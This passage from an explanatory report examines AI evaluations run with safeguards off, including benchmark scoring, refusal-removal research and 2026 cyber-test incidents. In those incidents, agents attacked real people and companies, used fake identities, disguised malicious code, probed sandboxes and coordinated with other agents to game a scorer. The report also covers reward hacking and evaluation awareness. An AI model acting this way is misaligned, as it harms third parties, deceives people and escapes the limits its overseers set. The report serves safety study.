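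In the United States, this access rests on agreements between the developers and CAISI, which is part of NIST. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST writes that developers frequently give CAISI models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, so that it can evaluate them thoroughly.

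That is a change from early 2025, when Bowen and colleagues found that government bodies and other outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because they couldn't get access to versions without them. The change may not have reached everyone, since in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues still described outside access as inconsistent and often limited to days.

The EU's Code also requires qualified independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test models, according to the rule quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues classified the kinds of access that evaluators might get to a model before release.

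| Depth of access | What evaluators can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning; use a helpful-only version; switch classifiers on or off |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model on their own data; see the probability of each possible next token and some activations; see how the classifiers responded |
| White-box | Inspect and change all the activations; fine-tune with their own training objective; test the classifiers separately from the model |

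Switching off the classifiers is in the top row, so it is a fairly modest form of access. Evaluators who can do it may still be unable to fine-tune the model, and Charnock and colleagues expect fine-tuning to give a more reliable estimate of the limits of the model's capabilities. Studying the classifiers requires deeper access than switching them off.

Charnock and colleagues combine these depths with the amount of information evaluators receive, such as training data and the company's own test results, to define three access levels. AL1, with black-box access and minimal information, might suit a minor update. AL2, with grey-box access and substantial information, is for models much more capable than their predecessors. AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information, is for the largest advances, or for cases where the decision to release depends on the results.

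Time matters as much as depth of access, because evaluators need time to build scaffolding, repair failed tests and repeat them. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. But over a longer period the developer may keep changing the model, and the evaluators may end up with results for a version the developer never releases.

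### Objections to these tests

Some critics object that the conditions are unrealistic, and AISI agrees that they are. This objection is weak when the test measures ability, because the purpose is to find out what the model could do for someone who had got past the safeguards. It is stronger when people use the same test to predict how often a model will misbehave. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled what the agents did, and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

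Another objection is that the tests produce dangerous material. A full transcript might name a pathogen or describe a way around a company's safeguards, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can limit these risks with measures common in other industries, such as keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, logging their activity, and redacting hazardous details from reports. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments. But outsiders can't check a result if secrecy keeps them from seeing how the evaluators got it.

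The most serious objection is that a test can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. After the July exercise, in which agents targeted real people and organisations, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

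AISI responded by tightening network controls and monitoring rather than leaving the classifiers on. This makes sense for a capability test, because blocking the model would hide what it can do, while limiting where it can connect still lets evaluators measure most of it. The limits make the test less realistic, since a real attacker can reach any site on the internet. An evaluator can restore some realism by installing the necessary tools in advance, or by allowing connections only to the sites that supply them.

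## The same model measured with and without its safeguards

A score measured with classifiers off is more useful next to a score for the same model with them on. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 offer the clearest comparison, because they have the same weights and only Fable 5 has the extra classifiers. If the two score differently under the same test conditions, the cause must be either the safeguards or chance.

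Fable 5's scores are harder to interpret than Mythos 5's because Claude Opus 4.8 answers many of the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag. Anthropic describes Fable 5's overall behaviour as generally a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, and its test results are a mixture too.

### Cyber scores

Anthropic reports results for Mythos 5 with its safeguards off on four cyber tests:

- Firefox 147 gives the model known crashes in the Firefox browser and asks it to turn one into a working attack, without some of the browser's usual defences in the way.
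- ExploitBench gives it 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The model can earn up to 16 flags per flaw, from triggering a crash to running code of its own.
- OSS-Fuzz asks it to find a flaw in up-to-date open-source software, with no hints, and to start building an attack on it.
- CyberGym gives it short descriptions of 1,507 known flaws and asks it to reproduce each one.

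| Test | Measure | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a working attack | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Flags captured over three attempts | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model could at least write to memory it shouldn't | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Flaws reproduced on the first attempt | 83.8% | 78.1% |

On Firefox, Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8, which frequently gained partial control of the program but rarely turned that control into a complete attack. On CyberGym, the two models differed by less than six points.

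Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5 because it inferred that the model would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. If that is right, Fable 5's safeguards remove about 90% of Mythos 5's successes on Firefox, but only about 7% on CyberGym. The classifiers may work equally well on both tests, but flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8, so the safeguards can withhold only what that weaker model can't do. If the system blocked flagged requests outright, the user would get no help with them from either model.

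The inference is reasonable, but the match may not be exact. On ExploitBench, where attempts could run to 300 turns, Opus 4.8 would start with an average of 27 turns of the stronger model's work already done, which could make Fable 5 do better than Opus 4.8 alone. But the Opus 4.8 that takes over from Fable 5 has its own cyber safeguards, which could make Fable 5 do worse, since Anthropic states that it ran ExploitBench with all safeguards off, apparently for Opus 4.8 too. Running Fable 5 with fallback on the same tests would show which effect is larger.

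### Scores on other work

Fable 5 scored almost the same as Mythos 5 on ordinary software tasks, which rarely trigger the classifiers. On the standard version of SWE-bench, which has models fix real bugs in open-source projects, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Mythos 5, 95% for Fable 5 and 88.6% for Opus 4.8. On a harder version, the scores were 80.3%, 80% and 69.2%. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer with mouse and keyboard.

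Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, falls between these and the cyber tests. Anthropic ran 89 tasks five times each, and Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. If the flagged tasks were typical of the whole test and Opus 4.8 did as well on them as on the rest, Fable 5 should have scored:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

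It scored 2.6 points lower. The classifiers may flag the tasks on which the stronger model's lead is largest, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when it takes over a task another model has started. The difference could also be due to chance, because with 445 independent attempts, the 95% margin of error on Fable 5's score alone would be about 3.4 points.

The cyber classifiers also block the type of task that makes up ProgramBench, so Anthropic gives no separate score for Fable 5. The benchmark asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation, which resembles the way an attacker would take software apart. Anthropic reports scores of 84–93% for Mythos 5 and 79–88% for Opus 4.8, depending on how many rounds of work the model gets.

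For most kinds of harmful request, Anthropic found no measurable difference between the two configurations. It sent both configurations harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with no system prompt. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% (± 0.20) of them and Fable 5, with its classifiers and fallback active, to 96.94% (± 0.21). Most of those policy areas, which include violence, child safety and election integrity, lie outside the new classifiers' categories, so harmless responses there depend on the model's training. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's chat app made a larger difference, raising Fable 5's rate to 98.51%.

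### An audit for misuse

Anthropic's main alignment assessment, which looks for bad behaviour rather than skill, tested Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards. To see what the public would encounter, the company added a smaller audit of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the classifiers it was running in early June 2026 switched on. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 acted as the attacker and ran about 440 investigations of each model, of up to 50 actions each, using only scenarios designed to draw out misuse.

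Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than the other two, and in over half of its conversations at least one request fell back to Opus 4.8. It's not obvious why it did better than Opus 4.8, which handled part of so many of those conversations. Fable 5's underlying model may have been better at refusing whatever the classifiers let through, or switching models may have disrupted attacks that were working. The published results don't separate these effects.

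This audit compares three products with their safeguards on. It can't show how much Fable 5's classifiers contributed, because Anthropic didn't repeat it on Mythos 5 without them. The main assessment can't replace that missing test, because it used about 2,900 investigations per model, two different attacker models and a much wider range of scenarios.

### How outside testers scored refusals

Outside benchmarking firms generally had access only to Fable 5, and most used the API, which refuses flagged requests unless the customer turns on fallback. The firms had to decide how to handle these refusals, and their choice could put the same model near the top of a ranking or far down it.

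| Scoring choice | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Let Opus 4.8 answer flagged tasks and count its answers | What a customer gets with fallback on |
| Count every refusal as a failure | What a customer gets with fallback off |
| Score only the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone | What the stronger model can do on tasks the classifiers leave alone |
| Test Mythos 5 with its safeguards off | What the stronger model can do on all tasks |

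Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before launch, made the first choice. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and ranked first. About 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions, fell back to Opus 4.8. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of practical work tasks. The rate depends heavily on the subject, which is one reason it can differ from Anthropic's figure of less than 5%. Another is that Anthropic's figure is a share of sessions, not tasks, and one session may contain many requests.

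For Fable 5.1, the version released in September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. The earlier rate was about twice as high, but it was a share of tasks, so the two can't be compared directly. If a fallback model wrote only the last paragraph of a response, the earlier measure would count the whole task, while the newer one would count only the tokens in that paragraph.

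Vals AI, another benchmarking firm, also used fallback, with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused. According to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the firm did this because the programming interface refused so many questions, especially about biology and cybersecurity. Fallback mainly affected four benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

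*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, also reports Vals AI's results with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, this scoring lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, it lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, presumably because the index contains few tasks that the classifiers flag.

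The lower GPQA figure, 55.56%, mostly reflects how often Fable 5 refused. If Opus 4.8 was right on the refused questions as often as Fable 5 was on the others, then Fable 5 answered 55.56 / 93.18, or about 60%, of the questions and was right on about 93% of those. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 is nearly the same, at 94.1%, so 55.56% badly understates the model's scientific knowledge. It is, however, a realistic figure for a chemistry company that calls Fable 5 from its own software and hasn't turned on fallback.

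The score with fallback can mislead in the other direction. GPQA Diamond no longer separates the best models, and Anthropic plans to stop using it. When the weaker model can also answer nearly all the questions, you can learn almost nothing from a 93% score with fallback about how often the stronger model was available. On a test where the two models differ more, the same amount of fallback would lower the score noticeably.

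Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 23 of 267 attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks involved a fallback to another model, and that counting those attempts as failures lowers the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. The difference is 16 attempts, so the product passed 16 of the 23 attempts with a fallback (70%), compared with 211 of the 244 without one (86%). The comparison is rough because only 23 attempts involved a fallback, and the flagged tasks may also have been harder to begin with.

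### Refusals partway through a task

Scoring gets harder when the classifiers fire in the middle of a long task. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agentic tasks, Fable 5 sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the change in a separate log, not in its answer. The testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. The Batch gives these pass rates:

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
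|---|---|---|---|
| Those that Fable 5 finished alone | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | – | – |
| All | 22.0% | 24.0% | – |

The top row is the best available comparison of the models themselves, because all three scores cover the same tasks. It doesn't show how Fable 5's underlying model would have done on the diverted tasks. Many of those are scientific, and they might suit the model better or worse than the tasks in the top row. The bottom row is more useful to a customer choosing between products.

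The Batch's figures are not fully consistent. It reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, but if 35% had been diverted with a 17.6% pass rate, the overall rate would be 21.0%, not 22.0%. An overall rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted. The testers may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently, or weighted the tasks unequally. There was clearly a loss, but its exact size is uncertain.

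LatchBio found a similar pattern when it ran Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks. On most of them, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these cases it had opened a file of raw biological data, so the file's contents, not the user's question, may have triggered the refusal. Without a fallback, the customer loses that progress, and simple pass/fail scoring gives the model the same zero as one that didn't know where to start.

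Anthropic stores Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and this prevented one independent measurement. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to send its secret test questions to a service that would store them.

### Scores before and after a change of classifiers

Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 and re-released it with an additional cyber classifier. Testers could also compare the product's results on the same benchmark before and after this change.

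Mercor, which runs benchmarks of professional work, published its first results for Fable 5 in June in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). After the second release, Mercor reported in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that the model scored 54.8% on the same software engineering test, down about 10 points. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so the drop roughly halved Fable 5's lead over it.

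Almost the entire loss was in the half of the test where the model diagnoses faults from the logs and measurements of running software, and the score there fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. In the other half, where the model connects software systems, the score fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. Mercor attributes the overall drop to the new classifier, which flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sends them to Opus 4.8. On APEX-Agents, which covers law, banking and consulting, Fable 5 solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 in June.

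This is stronger evidence about a classifier's effect than a comparison between firms, since Mercor ran both tests itself. It would be stronger still if Mercor had reported how often the system fell back in each run. Anthropic may have changed other things between the two releases, but a general decline would probably have shown up on APEX-Agents as well. After the second release, customers who had chosen Fable 5 in June for its skill at diagnosing faults had a product with the same name that was much worse at it.

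### The safety gap in open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a classifier. The model's main protection is then its training to refuse, which a user can undo. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, presents software that measures how much more help a model gives with dangerous requests once that training is undone.

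They tested two families of models, Meta's Llama 3, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Newer models have long since surpassed both families, but their wide range of sizes is useful for this purpose. The software removes refusals either through a small amount of further training or through refusal ablation, which finds the pattern in the model's activations that goes with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it.

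Nobody has published a set of truly dangerous questions with correct answers, for obvious reasons, so Dombrowski and colleagues multiply two separate measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. These questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers instead of refusing.

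For the Llama models, accuracy in biology rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest. Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. Multiplying accuracy by compliance at those rates, the smallest model would score about 0.03 with refusals and 0.52 without them, and the largest would score 0.04 and 0.81. The gap between the two scores would be about 0.5 for the smallest model and about 0.77 for the largest, because the larger model knows more. Qwen showed the same trend.

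The original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, except for one 70-billion-parameter Llama model that complied much more often than the others. A regulator who tested only the originals would therefore see little sign that larger models posed a greater risk.

The absolute numbers are less reliable than the trend. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random would get 25% right and, with 95% compliance, would score 0.24. A model may also be able to pick the right option but unable to give usable instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. They also caution that two families are too few to establish a general rule.

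Removing the refusals can also damage the model. After further training, the models' answers to harmless trivia questions were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse, although the larger models lost less. Refusal ablation had no noticeable effect on quality. The damage from further training didn't show up in the multiple-choice scores, so someone who relied on them alone could miss it.

FAR.AI measured the effect of a different safeguard from the one that separates Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Its toolkit removes a model's training to refuse, which Mythos 5 still has. Measuring the equivalent gap for Anthropic's model would require comparing Mythos 5 with its helpful-only version on the same dangerous tasks, which Anthropic did not do directly. FAR.AI's gap also cannot be added to the one between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to get a total effect of safeguards, because the two were measured on different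 models and tasks, and in different units.

### The effort behind the gap

A pair of scores shows how much more a person could do without a safeguard, but not how hard the safeguard would be to bypass. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 would lead Opus 4.8 by 80 points whether a jailbreak of Fable 5 took ten minutes or ten years to find. Similarly, if a developer trained an open-weight model so that its refusals were far harder to remove, and someone eventually removed them, the toolkit could measure the same gap as before.

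The effort also depends on who is trying. A customer with trusted access to Mythos 5 for cyber work needs no jailbreak. Someone who stole the weights would avoid Anthropic's classifiers but would still have to remove the model's own refusals. An ordinary user of Fable 5 has to defeat the classifiers, and only attack tests like those run by AISI and Gray Swan's participants can show how long that takes.

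An attacker who gets past the classifiers may still get worse results than the model did in the classifiers-off test, because disguising a request can make the model much less accurate, as Cunningham and colleagues found. Mythos 5's 88.4% on Firefox is therefore probably too high an estimate for someone who relies on a jailbreak, though it may be about right for someone who steals the weights and removes the refusals without damaging the model.

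## What models did in tests run without classifiers

When evaluators switch off a model's classifiers, only its alignment training and the limits of the test environment keep it within its task. In several cyber tests in 2026, the agents could reach the internet, and their training didn't stop them from attacking real people and companies.

### AISI's exercise in July 2026

On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI was running agents on two cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. Staff soon found that one agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They stopped every run within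 an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on July 25.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those ten runs used Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
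| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs weren't independent, and some of the nine may have gone wrong because an earlier one did. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. If the runs had been independent and the first two models equally prone to going wrong, Sol would have had such a large lead by chance less than 2% of the time.

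The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence about any one of them. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model as prone to incidents as Mythos 5 would have none in nine runs about one time in eight.

One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in a single line of activity. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the agent first failed with the methods the exercise intended. It then noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly connected to GitHub, and wrongly concluded that an unrelated project there belonged to its target. It tried to add malicious code to that project. This would have been a supply-chain attack, which reaches a victim through software the victim installs.

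The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected the code. The agent then created several fake identities and used them to vouch for it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the malicious code. The maintainer refused again, and the session ran out of time. Anthropic called the use of fake identities a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in any internal evaluation.

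AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it considers several cases close calls because only an alert person prevented harm. In one case, a member of the public was suspicious of a file and opened it in an isolated environment.

AISI lists several contributing causes. The agent was persistent, the task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live. No one had instructed the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. AISI doesn't think the faulty prompts fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted this way even with the instructions they needed.

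### Agents that weren't supposed to be online

Unlike AISI's agents, the Claude models in four other incidents, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), got internet access by accident. All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a target machine to retrieve a secret. The same outside partner built all the exercises. Every prompt included a statement that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The cyber safeguards were off, as is usual in such tests.

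- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside machines installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.
- An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It searched the neighbouring network addresses, broke into an unrelated system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
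- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. Three other runs of the same exercise went after the same company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and then got into a third party's machine, where it read one person's private information.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This suggests that Anthropic's records contain no other similar case, but four in 481 million isn't a rate of misbehaviour, because most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone.

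Other companies had incidents too. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that an outside tester's mistake gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access in July, and that the model exploited a flaw in a real website and altered its database.

During an internal cyber evaluation at OpenAI, agents got around controls meant to block internet access and then broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

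OpenAI later found that its production safeguards would have prevented the attack, which implies that at least some of them weren't running. The finding covers the safeguards together, so it doesn't show what effect the classifiers alone would have had.

A correct configuration would have kept the Anthropic and Meta agents offline. OpenAI had controls in place but needed stronger ones. AISI's agents did not break out of containment, because the evaluators themselves had given them access.

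### Tasks with no honest solution

Several agents turned to outside targets after their own tasks became impossible. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up as soon as it had cut off its target. The command for ending the task didn't work, so it kept going and tried to quit seven more times.

Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run from the point where the target disappeared, this time telling the model it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns every time. When Anthropic replayed the run from a later point, where the model was already debating whether the internet it saw was real, the model quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

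The four prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Opus 4.7 identified its new target as a real company but acted on the assumption that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. In replays from the point of the attack, it interacted with the company's systems about 69% of the time. Evidence that the business was real and years old hardly changed this rate. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and those interactions were mostly harmless reading. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

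Better task design would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, and perhaps the Opus 4.6 one, but it would have helped less with Mythos 5. That model stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it, immediately before a harmful step, which systems were in scope, but only 40% of the time when the same reminder came three turns earlier.

### What alignment training failed to prevent

Mythos 5 usually justified its attacks by claiming that everything around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted this claim and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September, it withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

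It changed its mind partly because of a comparison. Anthropic showed the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the PyPI attack, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% as real during the attack. The model could recognise evidence that the systems were real, but not while it was pursuing a plan that depended on that evidence being fake.

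Changing the evidence had little effect on what the model did. At one point, signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

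Anthropic also examined the model's activations and found weak signs of doubts that the model did not express. Anthropic doesn't treat these signs as decisive, because the tool that translates activations into words sometimes produces false descriptions.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes similar experiments that AISI ran on its own incident. When a transcript grows too long during a task, the software replaces it with a summary of the work so far, which the model then relies on. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with software simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

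With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Asking a model questions is a less reliable way to assess its alignment if the model can give the right answer and then do the opposite. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may carry over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. They found the same inconsistency in five other models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the inconsistency was clear in just three Anthropic models.

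Anthropic replayed the AISI transcript and published its results the same day in October. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Infobae reports that a warning in the model's notes about harm to real people, added before the attack began, cut Mythos 5's rate from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

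Anthropic calls this momentum, and the fading effect of the scope reminders in the PyPI case fits that explanation. If the explanation is right, a check before every action will help more than a careful instruction at the start of a 30-hour task.

Anthropic found no single cause in its training for the model's unusual misalignment, but it concluded that one decision probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on exercises in which the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only for accepting that. Staff found the version without these exercises much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released that one. The company now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

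Training may also have taught Mythos 5 that its surroundings are usually fake. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying the website or application was simulated. In one episode, it paid with a colleague's credit card. That website was a mock-up, as websites in training usually are, so the model had many opportunities to learn this assumption, which failed badly on the real internet.

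### Repeating the incidents in simulation

Because a handful of transcripts can't show how often a model behaves this way, Anthropic built exercises in which an AI auditor simulates the environment. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lies outside the stated scope, and Anthropic counts a run as severe if the model, for example, fakes an identity, plants malicious code or breaks into a third party's system. In another, the model has an ordinary programming job that it can't finish without probing or breaking its sandbox, the sealed environment it works in.

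| Model | Severe action in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The roughly 30% rates of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are an improvement on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but both models did worse in the hacking exercise than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. That column shows one very bad model, Mythos 5, rather than steady progress. The sandbox column does show progress, though Sonnet 4.6 is the worst model in it, not Mythos 5 as Anthropic's caption claims.

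The sandbox results also show that this isn't only a problem of hacking exercises, since the jobs were ordinary software and data work.

Anthropic warns against treating the percentages as rates of bad behaviour in real use. The auditor tries to draw out such behaviour, and nobody knows how often a customer's agent faces an impossible task with unclear permissions.

A third exercise imitated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight models in the table carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack (earn rewards by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it) attacked in 38% of runs. This is the best evidence that flawed training exercises can produce such behaviour, because researchers changed the training on purpose and then saw the result.

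AISI has also tested OpenAI's models in simulation. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. Part of the gap may reflect a difference in skill, since these figures exclude failed attempts.

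### Evaluation awareness

A weakness of all these simulations is that the model may detect that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replay experiments because it showed this awareness too often for them to trust the results. Similar doubts apply to the 29.2% figure, which comes from a different test.

Awareness of being tested can make a model more or less likely to attack, depending on what it thinks is happening. A model that decides its targets are fake may attack because it sees no victim. This happened in Anthropic's hacking exercise, where every severe action came from a model that had described its surroundings as fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's severe runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. A model that suspects its *alignment*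 is being tested may instead behave well because it thinks someone is watching. Järviniemi and colleagues found that this suspicion generally led models not to attack.

In the incidents, Mythos 5 acted against real people after reasoning that nothing was real. This makes the same reasoning a much weaker excuse for an attack in a simulation, even though it is correct there. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it is in one. They add that some models claim to be in a simulation when they are in ordinary use.

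XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether Anthropic's newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. AISI's own wording is milder. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in its replays, and after reading the transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think the improvement "may be partially explained" by awareness of an alignment test.

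They don't rule out that better training helped too, and Anthropic has some evidence that it did. The company took a half-trained Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of alignment exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But Anthropic also measured this in simulated scenarios, so the score would have improved even if the extra exercises had mainly taught the model to recognise alignment tests. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would take a test that models can't tell from real work.

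AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks of access to its staff and to the records of its four incidents.

### Whether classifiers would have stopped the attacks

Anthropic ran the cyber classifiers from Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 over the transcripts of its three main incidents. All of the classifiers fired within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing the system prompt and the instructions. Anthropic concludes that the classifiers would have blocked each incident.

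This is useful to know because the transcripts record what a capable model actually did over many hours when nothing stopped it, which is hard to invent for a test. If the classifiers had missed these attacks, that would have been alarming for a product with the same weights as Mythos 5.

But the classifiers raised the early flags because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise, which they block whether or not the model stays within its limits. The result shows that Fable 5 would have refused to start these exercises or handed them to a weaker model. It doesn't show that a classifier can tell an authorised attack on a practice machine from an unauthorised attack on a company.

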